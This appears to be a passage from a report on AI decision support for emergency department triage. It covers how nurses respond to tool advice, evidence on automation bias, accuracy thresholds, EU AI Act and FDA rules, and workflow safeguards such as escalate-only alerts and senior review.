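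A proper comparison would require nurses to give a confidence figure for each patient before learning the outcome. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), three intensive-care clinicians similarly rated their certainty as they predicted whether patients would die within 30 days, using 72 selected cases at a point eight hours after arrival. At the triage desk, the rating would have to take only a second or two to avoid slowing down the decision.

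## What happens when nurses work with a triage tool

A tool that is more accurate than nurses can still make their triage worse. When the nurse and the tool agree, the patient usually gets the level the nurse would have chosen anyway. When they disagree, the nurse can correct a mistake by following the tool's advice, or make a new one if the advice is wrong. Most studies of language models in triage measure how often the advice is right, but not how nurses respond to it.

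### Errors corrected and errors caused

In this invented example, nurses working alone would put 300 of 1,000 patients at the wrong level, and a tool would do so for 200. The tool is wrong equally often about the patients the nurses get right and the ones they get wrong. It would therefore give the right level for 240 of the 300 patients the nurses get wrong, and the wrong level for 140 of the 700 they get right.

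Suppose the nurses accept a share *a* of the good advice that contradicts them and a share *b* of the bad advice that contradicts them. Then:

errors left = 300 − 240a + 140b

| How nurses respond when the tool disagrees | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Errors corrected | Errors caused | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| They always follow it | 100% | 100% | 240 | 140 | 200 |
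| They follow it half the time | 50% | 50% | 120 | 70 | 250 |
| They mostly spot bad advice | 70% | 20% | 168 | 28 | 160 |
| Bad advice persuades them more often | 30% | 60% | 72 | 84 | 312 |

Nurses who can't tell the tool's good advice from bad end up with an error rate between their own unaided rate and the tool's, but those who can may do better than either. In the last row, the tool adds 12 errors even though it is more accurate than the nurses.

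That row is more plausible than it looks, because nurses may be most reluctant to change the decisions they feel surest about, and some of those are wrong. In the Swiss test by Jordi and colleagues, 68 of 69 nurses undertriaged the same level 1 patient, so a tool that recommended level 1 would have contradicted nearly all of them. A nurse who has correctly put a borderline patient at level 2, but has doubts, may more readily accept a recommendation of level 3.

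The benefit shrinks if the tool makes the same mistakes as the nurses, which is likely if its developers trained it on the nurses' past decisions. Suppose 150 of the tool's 200 errors involve patients the nurses also misjudge. Nurses who accept 70% of good advice and 20% of bad advice would then correct 105 errors and cause 10, leaving 205 errors instead of 160.

The total number of errors can also fall while the number of dangerous ones rises. In the Californian records that Sax and colleagues studied, nurses overtriaged about nine times as often as they undertriaged, so the 300 errors might be 270 overtriaged patients and 30 undertriaged ones. If nurses corrected 168 cases of overtriage but undertriaged 28 more patients, the total would fall to 160 while the number of undertriaged patients rose to 58.

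### A prediction model in three US departments

The main evidence from live use comes from three emergency departments in one US health system, which introduced a triage tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. Andrew Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool and uses the same data to estimate its financial effects.

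The tool is a trained prediction model, not a language model. It uses the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, presenting complaint and current medical problems to estimate three probabilities:

- critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care
- emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next
- admission to hospital

If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5, depending on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short explanation within seconds, and can choose a different level.

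| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay, excluding patients who left early | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The main change was a shift from level 3 to levels 4 and 5. Level 3 patients often wait a long time for a bed, while many level 4 and 5 patients can go to a fast track, where they don't need one. After adjusting for other factors, Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool.

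These figures do not show whether nurses became better at identifying patients who needed critical care. The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after), although total visits rose by 7,840. Nurses may have stopped assigning level 2 to some patients who were fairly well, or they may have moved some sick patients down to level 3. Telling these explanations apart requires the share of critical-care patients whom nurses put at level 1 or 2 in each period, which the economic evaluation does not give. It refers to Taylor and colleagues' earlier paper for patient outcomes.

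The improvement in flow is also uncertain, because a before-and-after study can't separate the tool's effect from that of other changes. If the first department began using the tool in May 2021, its "before" period included the winter of 2020–21, when Covid-19 kept some patients away from hospitals. Shorter stays make room for more patients, but visits may have risen simply because those who had stayed away came back. Some of the evaluation's authors are affiliated with the diagnostics companies Danaher Diagnostics and Radiometer.

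A hospital may have a financial reason to buy such a tool even without evidence that it catches more emergencies. Levin and colleagues estimate that in a crowded department, a 5% gain in efficiency would cover a tool costing up to $66 per visit. That assumes most of the hospital's costs stay the same when it sees more patients. If each extra visit costs as much as the average one, the limit falls to $4.69.

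The study's most useful lesson for language models is that advice can reach a triage nurse within seconds, and that the triage levels nurses assign can change substantially after a tool is introduced, even when they are free to ignore it. A language model shown on the same screen might influence nurses as much, for better or worse. But it can't be assumed to be as accurate as the prediction model. The prediction model's developers can adjust its thresholds and expect the same inputs to produce the same recommendation, whereas several language models assigned different triage levels when researchers reworded a prompt or added an irrelevant line.

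The explanations differ too. The prediction model's software estimates how much each input, such as a low oxygen saturation, contributed to the result and turns this into a sentence. A language model generates an explanation that may not reflect how it reached the triage level. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that even the prediction model's explanations are approximations. A persuasive one may increase a clinician's trust without making errors easier to spot.

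In a study that epocrates summarises, Nover and colleagues (2025) asked nurses at triage to predict which patients would need admission. The nurses were 81.6% accurate and a machine-learning model was 85.4% accurate. Combining the two was no better than using the model alone. But predicting admission is only one part of triage, and a nurse's judgement may matter more in deciding who needs help immediately.

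### Advice from language models

Masanneck and colleagues ran an early test of ChatGPT as a triage adviser in *Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors* (2024). Doctors with no triage training used the Manchester scale to sort 124 written cases adapted from patients at a German hospital. Their agreement with the consensus of trained raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, averaged 0.68. ChatGPT running on GPT-4 scored 0.67. When the doctors used it for a second opinion, they scored 0.70, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

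The doctors and the model should have complemented each other, because the doctors tended to undertriage and the model to overtriage. A doctor who knew when to move towards the model's answer could have done better than either alone. The small gain suggests that the doctors could not reliably tell which of the model's suggestions to accept. The result is dated, since newer models have long replaced GPT-4, and it concerns doctors untrained in triage, who may use advice differently from experienced triage nurses.

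A trial of diagnosis with the same generation of model also found that the model did well alone but helped physicians little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

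There appears to be no completed prospective or randomised trial in which triage nurses used a language model's advice on live patients. Some prospective studies have compared models with staff. In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT scored 138 patients in Riyadh after doctors had triaged them. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 with nurses and paediatric specialists in Istanbul. Neither study tested whether staff triaged better with a model's help.

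Until recently, there was little evidence on triage tools of any kind. In *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) searched for studies from 2014 to 2024 that reported effects on workload, safety or triage performance, and found only eight.

Peking University's registered trial, *The Application of Large Language Model in Emergency Chest Pain Triage*, comes closer. It is enrolling an estimated 2,000 adults with chest pain and randomly assigning them to two groups. Patients in the experimental group talk to a language model called MedGuide-V5 while they wait, before or after routine triage. The trial excludes patients with unstable vital signs, so it will provide little evidence about the emergencies that are easiest to recognise. Its results may show how accurate the model is with real patients, but not how nurses respond when its assessment differs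 from theirs. An Iranian study, registered with IRCT, involves 132 emergency nurses but uses a chatbot to teach them triage, not to advise them on patients.

### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice despite evidence against it. According to Sánchez, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision support.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

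| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. When the wrong suggestion was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it more often than the others did. The equivalent in triage would be a junior nurse accepting an unnecessarily urgent level, and many general-purpose language models tend to err in that direction.

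The experiment is good evidence that trained people follow bad advice, but a hospital can't use the drop from 79.7% to 19.8% to predict how often its nurses would. The drop is between good advice and bad advice, rather than between no advice and bad advice, so part of it may come from good suggestions improving the ratings. The researchers also made 30% of the test suggestions wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The radiologists had only the image, while a triage nurse can ask another question or take the pulse again. But she has only a few minutes and is often interrupted.

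A tool can also mislead by giving no warning. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Similarly, if a triage tool alerts a nurse only when it disagrees with the triage level she assigned, she may take the lack of an alert as confirmation and stop looking for a problem she would otherwise have found. The study was small, though, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

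*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) summarises an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses judged whether the skin around a wound had softened from moisture. Correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about ten, enough to raise a 50% chance of being right to about 91%. Incorrect advice lowered accuracy, and more experienced staff did better overall.

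Advice from language models can have the same harmful effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians could consult a language model on six written cases. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, although all the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

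Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A triage nurse might be just as likely to follow a mistaken senior colleague as a mistaken tool. But a faulty tool can give the same bad advice to every nurse who uses it, not just the few a colleague advises on one shift.

### How accurate a tool would need to be

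Tajima used a simulation to estimate how accurate an AI tool must be before nurses can safely rely on it. The main model is:

error = R × (1 − A)

If a novice nurse facing a complex task follows the tool 88% of the time and the tool is 70% accurate, the error rate is 0.88 × 0.30, or about 26%. The tool must be at least 89% accurate to keep this nurse's error rate below 10%, and at least 78% accurate to keep it below 20%.

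This version assumes that a nurse who rejects the advice is always right. Tajima also tested a more realistic one:

error = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p)

Here p is the nurse's accuracy when she decides for herself. In the invented example (A = 0.8, p = 0.7 and R = 0.5), the error rate is 25%, the same as for nurses who follow the tool half the time. For the novice with a complex task, the tool's required accuracy rises only slightly because she seldom overrules it. If she is right 60% of the time on her own, it rises to 92% for the 10% target.

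According to the more realistic formula, experienced nurses who are right 80% of the time on their own at simple tasks would still be wrong at least 8.6% of the time with a perfect tool, because they would sometimes reject its correct advice. If they are right 70% of the time or less on their own, no tool can bring their error rate below 10%.

These thresholds are weak guidance for a hospital. Tajima estimated the link between accuracy and reliance from three experiments in which 3,502 members of the public predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima assumed the effects of a nurse's experience and the task's complexity. The experiments mostly measured reliance as agreement with the computer, which includes people who would have given the same answer anyway. Both formulas also assume that nurses follow good and bad advice equally often. In a variant where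 nurses follow only half as much of the bad advice, the accuracy needed for the 20% target falls from 78% to 52%.

Tajima presents the thresholds as illustrations and calls for tests with nurses. Applying the thresholds to triage would also require a better reference standard than nurses' labels. Those labels are wrong too often to show whether a tool is 89% accurate.

In the underlying experiments, when the computer's stated accuracy fell from 95% to 60%, people's agreement with it fell only from about 82% to 75%. If nurses behave similarly, a hospital can't count on them to stop following a poor tool.

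### Triage nurses' own accounts

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 triage nurses at two large Shanghai hospitals in late 2025 for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. Ten had used an AI triage system. The nurses liked the prospect of quick suggestions and of a standard that would not vary with fatigue or experience. They worried about complex patients, data leaks and not knowing how the system reached its answers.

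The nurses were also unsure whether they or the system should lead. One asked, "Should I take the lead or should AI take the lead?" Nurses who had used a system could change its recommendation but had no clear rules about when to do so. Mao and colleagues suggest that junior nurses may therefore defer to the system, while senior nurses may hesitate to overrule it in case a dispute follows. A senior nurse worried about a dispute might accept a triage level she believes is wrong. The patient would then get the same wrong level as if automation bias had led her to accept it.

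Several complaints were about time, which accuracy studies seldom measure. One nurse said that windows kept popping up while the nurse was entering a patient's details, and that five or six more patients were waiting by the time the nurse finished. Another feared that the system would slow down at peak hours and lose what she had typed, forcing her to triage the patient again by hand. A tool that adds a minute per patient could delay everyone in the queue even if it made every triage level more accurate. The US prediction model avoids much of this work because it uses information that nurses already record.

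The interviews can't show how common these views are. One of the hospitals already used an AI system, and head nurses helped recruit the participants, which may have discouraged criticism. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* (2026) surveyed nurses in nine Shanghai departments, all of whom had used the same AI triage system for at least three months. Their intention to use it was linked to how risky they thought it was and how safe they felt speaking up at work (psychological safety). Because the nurses were surveyed only once, the study can't show which of these came first, and willingness to use a tool isn't evidence that it helps patients.

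*Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice* (2026), an observational study of three Danish departments, found that triage was a changing process of negotiation, not a one-off classification. A nurse might therefore reject a tool's advice at first and return to it after talking to a colleague, or accept it and change her mind when the patient looks worse. A trial that recorded only the first triage level would miss either change.

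## What the law requires of triage software

The nurses interviewed in Shanghai had no clear rules for when to overrule their triage system. The law covers this only in general terms, but in both the European Union and the United States it matters whether a clinician can check a tool's advice. EU law will require makers to design triage software so that staff can override it. In US law, whether the software is a medical device depends partly on whether a nurse has time to check its advice.

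### How the AI Act classes triage systems

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Point 5(d) of Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities in dispatching emergency services, "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include AI that prioritises patients in emergency departments among their examples of high-risk systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke also reads the provision as covering patient triage. Both readings depart from the literal wording, which is about dispatching triage systems and makes little sense in a hospital.

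Triage software is still high-risk if a nurse makes the final decision. In one of the Commission's examples, software that flags life-threatening emergency calls waiting in a queue is high-risk even though a human call-taker decides what to do. A tool that only suggests an ESI level would also be high-risk.

Annex III systems can be exempt from the high-risk class if they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or if they improve work that a person has already completed. The maker of a tool that checks the triage level a nurse has assigned might claim this exemption. The claim looks weak because systems that profile people cannot be exempt, and EU data protection law counts automated evaluation of a person's health as profiling.

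A program that only transcribed the triage interview would probably fall outside point 5(d), since the draft guidelines exclude a program that transcribes emergency calls. But if its maker combined it with a module that suggested a triage level, the Commission would treat the two as a single high-risk system.

### Medical device law and the two dates

Triage software can also be a medical device, in which case EU device law already applies to it. The lawyer Nils Lölfing, quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), describes the AI Act as a second layer on top of the device rules. That layer applies to AI devices that need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. These are roughly the devices in class IIa and above.

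The AI Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The new date depends on how a tool qualifies as high-risk.

| Triage tool | Route into the high-risk class | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device that needs a notified body | Article 6(1) and Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
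| Medical device that its maker can certify alone | Article 6(2) and Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Not a medical device | Article 6(2) and Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

The later date most likely applies to a language model that suggests an ESI level. The Commission's example of an Annex III system prioritises patients "without performing clinical assessment medical acts or diagnostic functions". A program that sorted the queue by waiting time and the levels nurses had already assigned might fit that description. A model that read the coughing man's saturation of 90% and suggested level 2 would be assessing how ill he was, which makes it a medical device except in unusual cases. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and is in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration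 or death, as undertriage can.

The date remains uncertain for a tool that is a medical device and also matches the description in Annex III. The 2026 regulation requires such a tool to go through the assessment in device law, but it does not expressly settle which date applies. Under the draft guidelines, Annex III is a fallback for tools that do not qualify through the device route, which suggests August 2028. A cautious maker would still take legal advice before relying on the extra eight months.

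Many products will have longer to comply. If a maker puts a tool on the market before the relevant date, the requirements apply only if its design changes significantly after that date, and the maker can keep selling the unchanged version. Replacing the tool's language model could well be a significant change, since different models often give the same patient different triage levels. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

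The Medical Device Regulation still applies during these delays. If a triage tool is a medical device, a hospital buying it today needs it to comply.

### What Article 14 demands

Human oversight is the subject of Article 14 of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces in its current form. The maker must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

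- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The maker can build these safeguards into the product, specify measures for the hospital to take, or both. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that formally allowed nurses to override the tool but disciplined them for doing so would have trouble showing that they had that authority.

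Article 14 requires the maker to enable staff to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it, as the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests. The article sets no minimum time for checking advice and no limit on how often staff may accept wrong advice. It does require that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could use that word to ask for evidence from tests with nurses.

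The oversight duty may also change before it applies to medical devices. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, which AI Act requirements it can limit because device law already gives equal or better protection. The oversight article is among those it could limit. Eglovitch describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the main rules for medical AI. In either case, makers would still have to deal with oversight, but perhaps as part of device approval.

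Two other provisions already apply. Hospitals and makers must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI systems sensibly, although the 2026 regulation makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of it. The regulation also allows them, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. A hospital could use such data to check whether a triage tool gives some groups less urgent levels, although the provision does not itself require this check.

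### The US test for decision support software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excluded decision support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance does not mention ESI, but its reasoning is easy to apply to a tool that suggests an ESI level.

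| To stay outside device law, the software must | A tool that suggests an ESI level |
|---|---|
| not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment | Passes if it uses single readings taken at triage, but fails if it analyses a continuous trace or hourly readings |
| analyse or display medical information | Passes, since symptoms, history and clinical guidelines all count |
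| support a health professional's decision without giving a specific directive | Doubtful, because a nurse counts as a health professional but a single level is a specific output |
| let the professional independently review the basis of the advice | Probably fails, because triage decisions are often urgent |

The FDA is willing to overlook a single recommendation under the third criterion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A maker might also satisfy the third criterion by showing the nurse the case for both level 2 and level 3. Neither would help the software meet the fourth criterion.

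The fourth criterion is the most important for triage. The FDA does not accept that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" meets it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The agency gives automation bias as a reason. It says this bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared, and that urgency makes the bias worse.

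In the FDA's examples, software that alerts staff to a possible stroke or sepsis is a device, and so is an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre. Software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain can avoid active regulation, but the same software for acute back pain after an injury cannot, because the patient may need immediate treatment. An emergency department's triage tool would handle many patients who may need immediate treatment.

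A maker could object that much of triage is not urgent, since a patient with a sprained ankle comes to no harm while the nurse decides between levels 4 and 5. The objection has some force. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has never defined "time-critical". The Cures Act's wording on independent review does not mention time. The limit comes from the FDA's interpretation, which does not bind the courts.

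But a general triage tool cannot exclude urgent patients in advance, because its purpose is to find them. The coughing man looked like a level 3 patient until the nurse saw his oxygen saturation. The argument would be stronger for a tool limited to patients whom a nurse had already judged safe to wait, but such a tool would be much less useful.

A nurse might be unable to review a language model's advice in the way the FDA expects, even with unlimited time. The agency recommends that makers describe the software's underlying data and validation results, and that the output show how the logic applied to the patient and which information was missing. In one FDA example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device, even though the decision is not urgent, because the doctor cannot see which variables influenced the advice. A language model's written explanation would not solve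 this problem, because it may be inaccurate. The stepwise design that Benning and colleagues tested would be easier to review because a nurse could check the model's answer to each ESI question, though she would still have only a few minutes to do so.

A tool that suggests an ESI level is therefore very likely a medical device in the United States. Its maker would normally need FDA clearance or approval before selling it.

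The FDA may still set separate expectations for language models. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the discussion paper rates risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A model that advises on triage would score fairly low on independence and high on consequences. The discussion paper asks for comments and creates no new duties.

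### Authorised tools and general chatbots

It is unclear whether any regulator has authorised a tool based on a language model to suggest triage levels in emergency departments. A hospital can check a particular product by asking its maker for the authorisation and reading the intended use it covers. Authorisation to detect strokes on brain scans, for example, would not cover suggesting ESI levels from a nurse's notes.

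A product may be in use without FDA authorisation. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that the US government is letting medical AI reach patients first, with proof of safety to come later. This is a second-hand account of a pilot programme, so a hospital offered a tool on that basis should ask the FDA what the programme allows.

How device law treats a product depends largely on the purpose for which the company offers it, and a company that sells a general chatbot may never have claimed that it can triage patients. The FDA would then have no triage claim to assess. The FDA regulates products rather than nursing practice, so a nurse who asks a chatbot for a second opinion is not necessarily breaking device law. But she has no validated accuracy figure and no instructions for this use, and the company can change the model without telling her.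 If the patient comes to harm, she and the hospital will have to explain why they relied on the chatbot.

US provider groups want the FDA to hold makers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. They argue that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This is a good argument for a product sold for triage, but a much weaker one when staff choose to use a general chatbot that its maker never offered for that purpose.

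In the EU, a hospital could take on the maker's duties. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. Once the high-risk requirements apply, a hospital that adopted a general chatbot as its triage tool might have to document the system and put it through the required assessment. The 2026 regulation requires the original company to help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Few hospitals could assess a commercial language model without that help. It is less clear whether one nurse's unofficial use would make the hospital a provider.

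Privacy law applies even to a single query. A US hospital generally needs a contract called a business associate agreement with the chatbot company before staff enter information that identifies a patient. EU data protection law has stricter rules for health data, and a nurse who pastes a triage note into a personal chatbot account could breach them even if the suggested triage level is correct.

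## Oversight arrangements in a busy department

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that staff be able to override a triage tool, but a nurse will override it only if she notices that it is wrong. She may have two to five minutes for the whole assessment. The Hong Kong hospital that Wong and Wong studied received 113,974 emergency visits in 2023, or one every 4.6 minutes around the clock. At that pace, a nurse can't work through the reasons for every suggestion. She can glance at the suggested level and judge whether it looks plausible, so having a human make the decision does not guarantee that the suggestion is checked carefully.

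Making staff acknowledge a warning doesn't guarantee that they will respond to it properly. A language model used in a chain of Kenyan clinics reviews the record during a visit and shows serious concerns as red alerts, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the tool in which an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts. The panel rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the panel considered their response justified in 28.4%. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes, much longer than a triage assessment.

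A department therefore has to build checks into how staff use the tool. Hospitals have used prediction tools in live triage, but no study appears to have compared any of the arrangements below with an alternative in that setting.

| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse records a level before seeing the tool's | The tool's answer sways her | Randomised trial on written diagnostic cases |
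| The tool can raise a patient's priority but not lower it | Bad advice leads to undertriage | Past records from Singapore |
| A senior nurse reviews disagreements | The nurse wrongly accepts or rejects advice | Small studies that compared decisions |
| The tool gives no answer without vital signs and a history | Advice rests on missing information | Live use in Kenyan clinics |
| The tool abstains when unsure | Confident errors | Written cases and past records |
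| Software withholds irrelevant personal details | The details change the level | Counterfactual tests |

### Recording the nurse's level first

If the nurse enters her own triage level before the tool's appears, the tool's answer can't become her starting point. This order matters more under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that AI advice shifted people's final judgements towards it, and that the shift was larger when they were short of time.

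It is less clear that this order produces better decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see a customised GPT-4's answers either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw the model's answers first scored 85% on written diagnostic cases. The others scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the model. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but those who saw the model's answers first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

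GPT-4 alone did about as well as either group, so seeing its answers early may have helped simply because they were usually good. Seeing a triage model's answers early could do more harm if the model is often wrong. The doctors also spent more than ten minutes on each case. Recording the nurse's triage level before the nurse sees the model's is a reasonable precaution, but nobody has shown that it reduces errors.

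The nurse's answer can also influence the model's. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's views. Yet when the doctor's answers came with the case, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's own list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model had not seen them. Triage software should therefore send the model the patient's record without the nurse's triage level, because the second opinion may otherwise partly repeat the first.

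The main drawback of this order is that the advice arrives late. The Kenyan clinics in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to reverse them. The clinics moved the check to the moment when a clinician finished filling in a field, and chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. In triage, the advice would have to appear after the nurse enters a level and before she tells the patient where to wait. Wong and Wong's system takes about a minute, which would probably be too slow.

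### Raising priority but never lowering it

Under an escalate-only rule, a tool may suggest level 2 for a patient the nurse has put at level 3, but never the reverse. Bad advice then can't lead her to downgrade a patient she has placed correctly. She could still take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*, discuss two possible rules for using a Singaporean tool called the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction. The tool, which is not a language model, estimates the risk of death within 30 days by adding up points for age, heart rate, breathing rate, two blood-pressure readings and history of cancer. Under a two-way rule, a score of at least 26 out of 59 would suggest moving the patient up one category on Singapore's four-category triage scale, and a lower score would suggest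 moving the patient down one. Under an escalate-only rule, a lower score would suggest no change. The nurse would make the final decision under either rule.

On past records, the two-way rule had an area under the curve of 0.828 for predicting death within 30 days, compared with 0.812 for the escalate-only rule and 0.722 for ordinary triage. The escalate-only rule also put more patients in the top category. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues prefer the two-way rule because extra top-priority patients can crowd out others who need care.

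The concern about crowding is sound, but the small difference between 0.828 and 0.812 is a weak reason to let a tool downgrade patients. That difference doesn't show how many patients who later died would have moved to a less urgent category, and a hospital would need that number before choosing the two-way rule. Deaths within 30 days are also an incomplete measure of who needed urgent care.

A tool that can only recommend more urgent triage levels would do little to shorten queues. In the three US departments that Levin and colleagues studied, the main change was a shift of patients from level 3 to the less urgent levels 4 and 5, so a hospital that barred a tool from recommending less urgent levels could not expect the same benefit.

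In their October 2026 meta-analysis, Ashour and El-Banna estimated how many extra escalations might accompany each missed emergency avoided. Per 10,000 visits, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients. These are modelled figures, not results from departments that adopted a tool. They concern AI triage in general, not language models or escalate-only rules in particular. The calculation is:

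missed patients = (1 − sensitivity) × critically ill patients

false escalations = (1 − specificity) × all other patients

Sensitivity is the share of critically ill patients whom triage identifies, and specificity is the share of other patients whom it correctly does not escalate. If 5% of patients are critically ill, 10,000 visits include 500 critically ill patients and 9,500 others. Missing 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients would then raise sensitivity by 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points, while the extra false escalations would lower specificity by only 0.5 to 1.3 points. Many general-purpose language models overtriage far more than that, so a hospital should not assume that one of them would raise sensitivity this much with so small a loss of specificity.

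The model also counts every false escalation as the same amount of extra work, but the harm depends on who else is waiting. In an invented example, eight level 3 patients are waiting and a doctor becomes free every ten minutes, so the first patient will wait 10 minutes and the last 80. A tool then moves the last two patients up to level 2. They now wait 10 and 20 minutes, an hour less each, while the other six each wait 20 minutes longer, so the total waiting time is the same. The change is worthwhile if the two patients are seriously ill. But if they are not, and one of the other six is the coughing man with a saturation of 90%, whom the nurse and the tool both left at level 3, the tool has delayed his care by 20 minutes.

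Some changes in triage level affect waiting times much more than others. At Wong and Wong's hospital in 2024, urgent patients typically waited about 32 minutes and non-urgent patients about 240. Moving a patient from category 4 to category 3 could therefore shorten their wait by more than three hours, so a limited number of alerts might be best used at that boundary.

### Sending disagreements to a senior nurse

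Wong and Wong propose a workflow in which their system issues no alert for most patients. If its category conflicts with the nurse's in a way that could affect safety, it alerts a senior nurse, who reads the explanation and either confirms the original category or makes it more urgent. The software records each alert and decision. Wong and Wong have not tested this workflow.

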